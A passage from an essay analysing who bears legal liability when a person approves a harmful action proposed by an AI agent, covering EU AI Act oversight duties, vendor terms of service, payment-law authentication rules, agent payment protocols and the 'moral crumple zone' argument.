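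The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. Under certain conditions, it would have let courts presume that a provider's failure to design a high-risk system for effective human oversight caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants still have to prove causation under ordinary national rules, and companies hold most of the evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a wider "many hands" problem, in which several companies develop and deploy an agent and each holds only part of the responsibility.

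If the recruiter was negligent, C-0417 would usually sue the firm, since most legal systems hold employers liable for what their staff do at work. One exception is in Germany, where an employer can avoid one form of this liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee with care. The training records a firm keeps for Article 26 of the AI Act could serve as evidence of that care.

The firm might then try to recover the money from the recruiter. German labour courts limit how much it can recover according to how careless the employee was. The employee generally pays nothing for slight negligence, shares the loss for ordinary negligence, and bears most or all of it for gross negligence or intent. Missing one wrong date among 200 prompts would probably count as slight negligence. A recruiter who approved a rejection after reading the correct date on the screen would risk having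 to pay more.

### Terms that make the user responsible

Vendors try to settle who bears the loss by contract. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover "dots", as it calls some of its agents, and related features. They state: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." They also require the user to provide oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences, including setting limits and reviewing actions.

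Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk agent must make effective oversight possible, whatever its customers have signed. A contract can decide whether a customer may sue the provider over a bad approval prompt, but it doesn't stop the authorities from fining the provider.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also make users responsible for all actions Claude takes on their behalf, and tell them not to rely on an action without independently confirming that it is accurate. As far as the law allows, the terms limit Anthropic's total liability to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. A subscriber who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120, however large their loss.

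C-0417 never agreed to these terms, so the cap doesn't limit a claim by C-0417. But users also promise to cover Anthropic's losses from claims over their use of the service. If an outsider successfully sued Anthropic, the company could ask the user to reimburse it, within the limits of applicable law.

Other vendors take a similar position. Loyal Agents, a project on the duties agents should owe users, surveyed four consumer products and found that none accepted a defined duty of care or a duty to ask for confirmation, and that paying for a subscription made little difference.

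Business customers in Europe may face similar limits on what they can recover. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that OpenAI's European terms cap claims by business users at twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. The terms also exclude indirect losses, including lost data.

Consumers have more protection in law than in these contracts. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. A term that made a consumer pay for every mistake by an agent, including mistakes that no prompt revealed, looks much more vulnerable to challenge than one that held the consumer to a purchase they had clearly confirmed. The directive doesn't protect businesses, but some national laws do. German courts, for example, can strike out unfair standard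 terms between companies.

No contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person under the Product Liability Directive. If Claude caused damage that the directive covers, the $100 cap wouldn't apply.

### "The user approved, so the user is responsible"

The argument behind these terms has obvious appeal. A person who reads "Delete all files in this folder?" and clicks "Allow" can hardly complain that the files are gone. But the conclusion follows only if:

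1. The approval was informed.
2. It was voluntary.
3. The harm was within what the user approved.
4. The supplier couldn't have foreseen that people would approve carelessly.

The prompt for C-0417 didn't give the recruiter enough information, because it showed neither the CV nor the agent's reason. The provider can respond that the recruiter could have looked them up. That argument is weaker for 200 routine requests than for one unusual one, and weaker still if nothing on the screen suggested a problem.

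Whether the click was voluntary depends on the person's alternatives. A consumer who can deny the agent's payment and make it by hand has a real choice, but the temporary worker with a quota has much less of one. The law doesn't normally treat this kind of pressure as cancelling consent, but the pressure is still a good reason for the employer, rather than the worker, to bear the consequences.

The scope of an approval can be disputed even when the prompt is clear. Someone who approves "Clean up temporary files" hasn't approved deleting a database, even if the same command does both. With "Always allow", the recruiter has approved a type of action without knowing which candidates it will affect. The provider could reply that a standing approval is meant to cover unknown cases. That is a fair reply about ordinary rejections, which the recruiter must have expected, but it is less convincing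 about rejections caused by a malfunction.

Foreseeability is now the weakest premise. After Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, a supplier can't plausibly claim that it didn't foresee careless approval. But the user still bears some responsibility, just as drivers are responsible for speeding even though car makers know that people will speed. If a supplier could foresee the carelessness and easily guard against it, it is sensible for the supplier and the user to share the loss.

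Even an approval that met all four conditions would bind only the person who gave it. The recruiter can accept a risk for themselves and perhaps for the firm, but not for C-0417, who never saw the prompt. The argument is therefore strongest when a user damages their own property, and weakest in hiring, lending or medicine, where the loss falls on someone else.

### What payment law requires before an approval counts

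Banks also ask people to approve actions on a screen, and EU law regulates those approvals in far more detail. Under the second Payment Services Directive of 2015, a customer paying online normally has to pass strong customer authentication, which requires independent proofs of identity from at least two of three categories: something the customer knows, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

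For online payments, the bank must also link the approval to its content:

1. The bank shows the customer the amount and the payee.
2. The customer authenticates, which generates a code specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The bank accepts the code only for that payment. If anyone changes the amount or the payee, the code becomes invalid.

An ordinary approval in the Model Context Protocol has nothing like this. Payment law is also stricter about standing approvals. A customer can put a payee on a list of trusted beneficiaries, or set up a series of equal payments to one payee, and the bank may then skip authentication for later payments. But the customer has to authenticate when creating the list or series. "Always allow" for a whole tool would be more like authorising payments of any amount to anyone.

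Even then, if a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank's record that someone used the card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised it. By this standard, the host's log of the recruiter's click would be weak evidence. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, the customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently.

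Linking the approval to a payee doesn't protect a customer who confirms the wrong one. Suppose an agent misreads an invoice and prepares a transfer to another company's account. The customer sees the amount, glances at the account number and approves. The payment is authorised, and under the traditional rule the bank only has to make reasonable efforts to get the money back.

The EU responded by requiring a further check by someone who has the information. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer and warn the customer if they don't match. If a bank fails to do this and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, the bank may have to refund the payment. A customer who ignores a clear warning will usually bear the loss. The nearest equivalent in hiring would be to require the provider to check the agent's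 dates against the CV before showing the recruiter an approval prompt.

In November 2025, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation that goes further. If a fraudster poses as the customer's bank and tricks them into approving a payment, the real bank would have to refund it, provided that the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. This would apply even if the customer saw the right amount and payee when approving the payment, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent.

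A payment is much easier to review in an approval prompt than a hiring decision, because the amount and the payee are most of what a customer needs to know, and both fit on a phone screen. A recruiter couldn't tell from any two fields whether C-0417 deserved the rejection.

### Signed approvals for agents that shop

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies linked approvals to agents. In its original design, a user who is present signs a "cart mandate", a digital record of the exact items and price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an "intent mandate" with limits, such as a maximum price. Anyone who checks the signature can tell whether the record has changed since the user signed it.

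A signed record would settle many disputes about what the user approved. If the user signed for one pair of shoes at €90 and the agent bought two, the record shows the discrepancy. But if the user signed for the wrong size, the record shows only that the mistake was there when they signed. The protocol also can't override consumer law on who bears the loss.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* lists such protocols, disclaimers and confirmation prompts as ways for companies to manage their responsibility for agents that buy things. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a person who makes a mistake when dealing with another party's automated system can sometimes undo the transaction if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. A confirmation prompt provides that chance, which makes it less likely that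 the person can undo the transaction, so the prompt may protect the seller even when it does little for the buyer.

### Three approvals and who pays for them

Imagine three people who click "Allow". The recruiter approves a discriminatory rejection. A developer at an online shop approves a setup script that looks routine but deletes the customer database. A consumer approves a €900 transfer that an agent has addressed to the wrong company. On ordinary assumptions, the outcomes look like this:

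| | Could a regulator impose a fine? | Who might get compensation? | Who probably bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory rejection | Yes, under the GDPR now and the AI Act from December 2027 | The candidate, under the GDPR or equality law | The firm or its client, unless a contract passes some of it to the vendor |
| Deleted customer database | Probably not under the AI Act; possibly under the GDPR if security was poor | Customers who can prove damage; the shop only within the vendor's contract | Mostly the shop |
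| Transfer to the wrong company | Probably not for the approval itself | The consumer, from the bank if it failed to check the name, or from the company that received the money | The consumer, if the bank gave a clear warning and the money can't be recovered |

The shop may bear more of the loss than it expects. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover its data, the vendor's terms may cap its claim at a year's fees, and its customers may claim against it under the GDPR if it failed to keep their data secure. Its best protection is a recent backup. The developer would probably pay little or nothing under rules like Germany's, as long as the prompt concealed what the script would do.

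Small changes to the facts can change who bears the loss. If a private customer had stored family photos with the shop and the deletion destroyed the only copies, that customer might have a claim against the agent's manufacturer. If the consumer's agent had used a saved card and the bank hadn't asked for strong authentication, the bank would be in a much weaker position. It is unclear whether a payment is unauthorised when the customer told an agent to pay but never approved that payee.

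### The moral crumple zone

The law often protects the person who approved a harmful action from having to pay for the harm, but they may still be blamed for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

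One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but operators believed it was closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators. Similarly, the recruiter's prompt accurately displayed the agent's proposal but gave no sign that the proposal rested on a mistake.

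An approval prompt is well suited to producing this effect because it records one person's name, a time and the word "allowed", while the decisions that made a mistake likely are harder to trace. Neither the person who chose to leave out the CV nor the person who set the quota appears in the log of C-0417's rejection.

The usual reply is that people who bear no responsibility for a decision have less reason to take care over it. Some evidence supports this. In an experiment with a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people relied less blindly on automated advice if they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. If a firm promised never to hold recruiters responsible for approvals, they might approve actions even faster.

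Elish's argument doesn't require that promise, because it objects only to blaming people who lack control. A recruiter who has the CV, the time and permission to refuse can fairly be held responsible for ignoring an obvious error. German rules on employee liability draw roughly this distinction by making the employee's share of the loss depend on how careless they were. Most of the financial loss should still fall on the firm and the provider, because they can change the prompt, the workload and the agent. A temp with 200 prompts to review won't have more time to read them under threat of damages, but a firm facing that threat might lower the quota.
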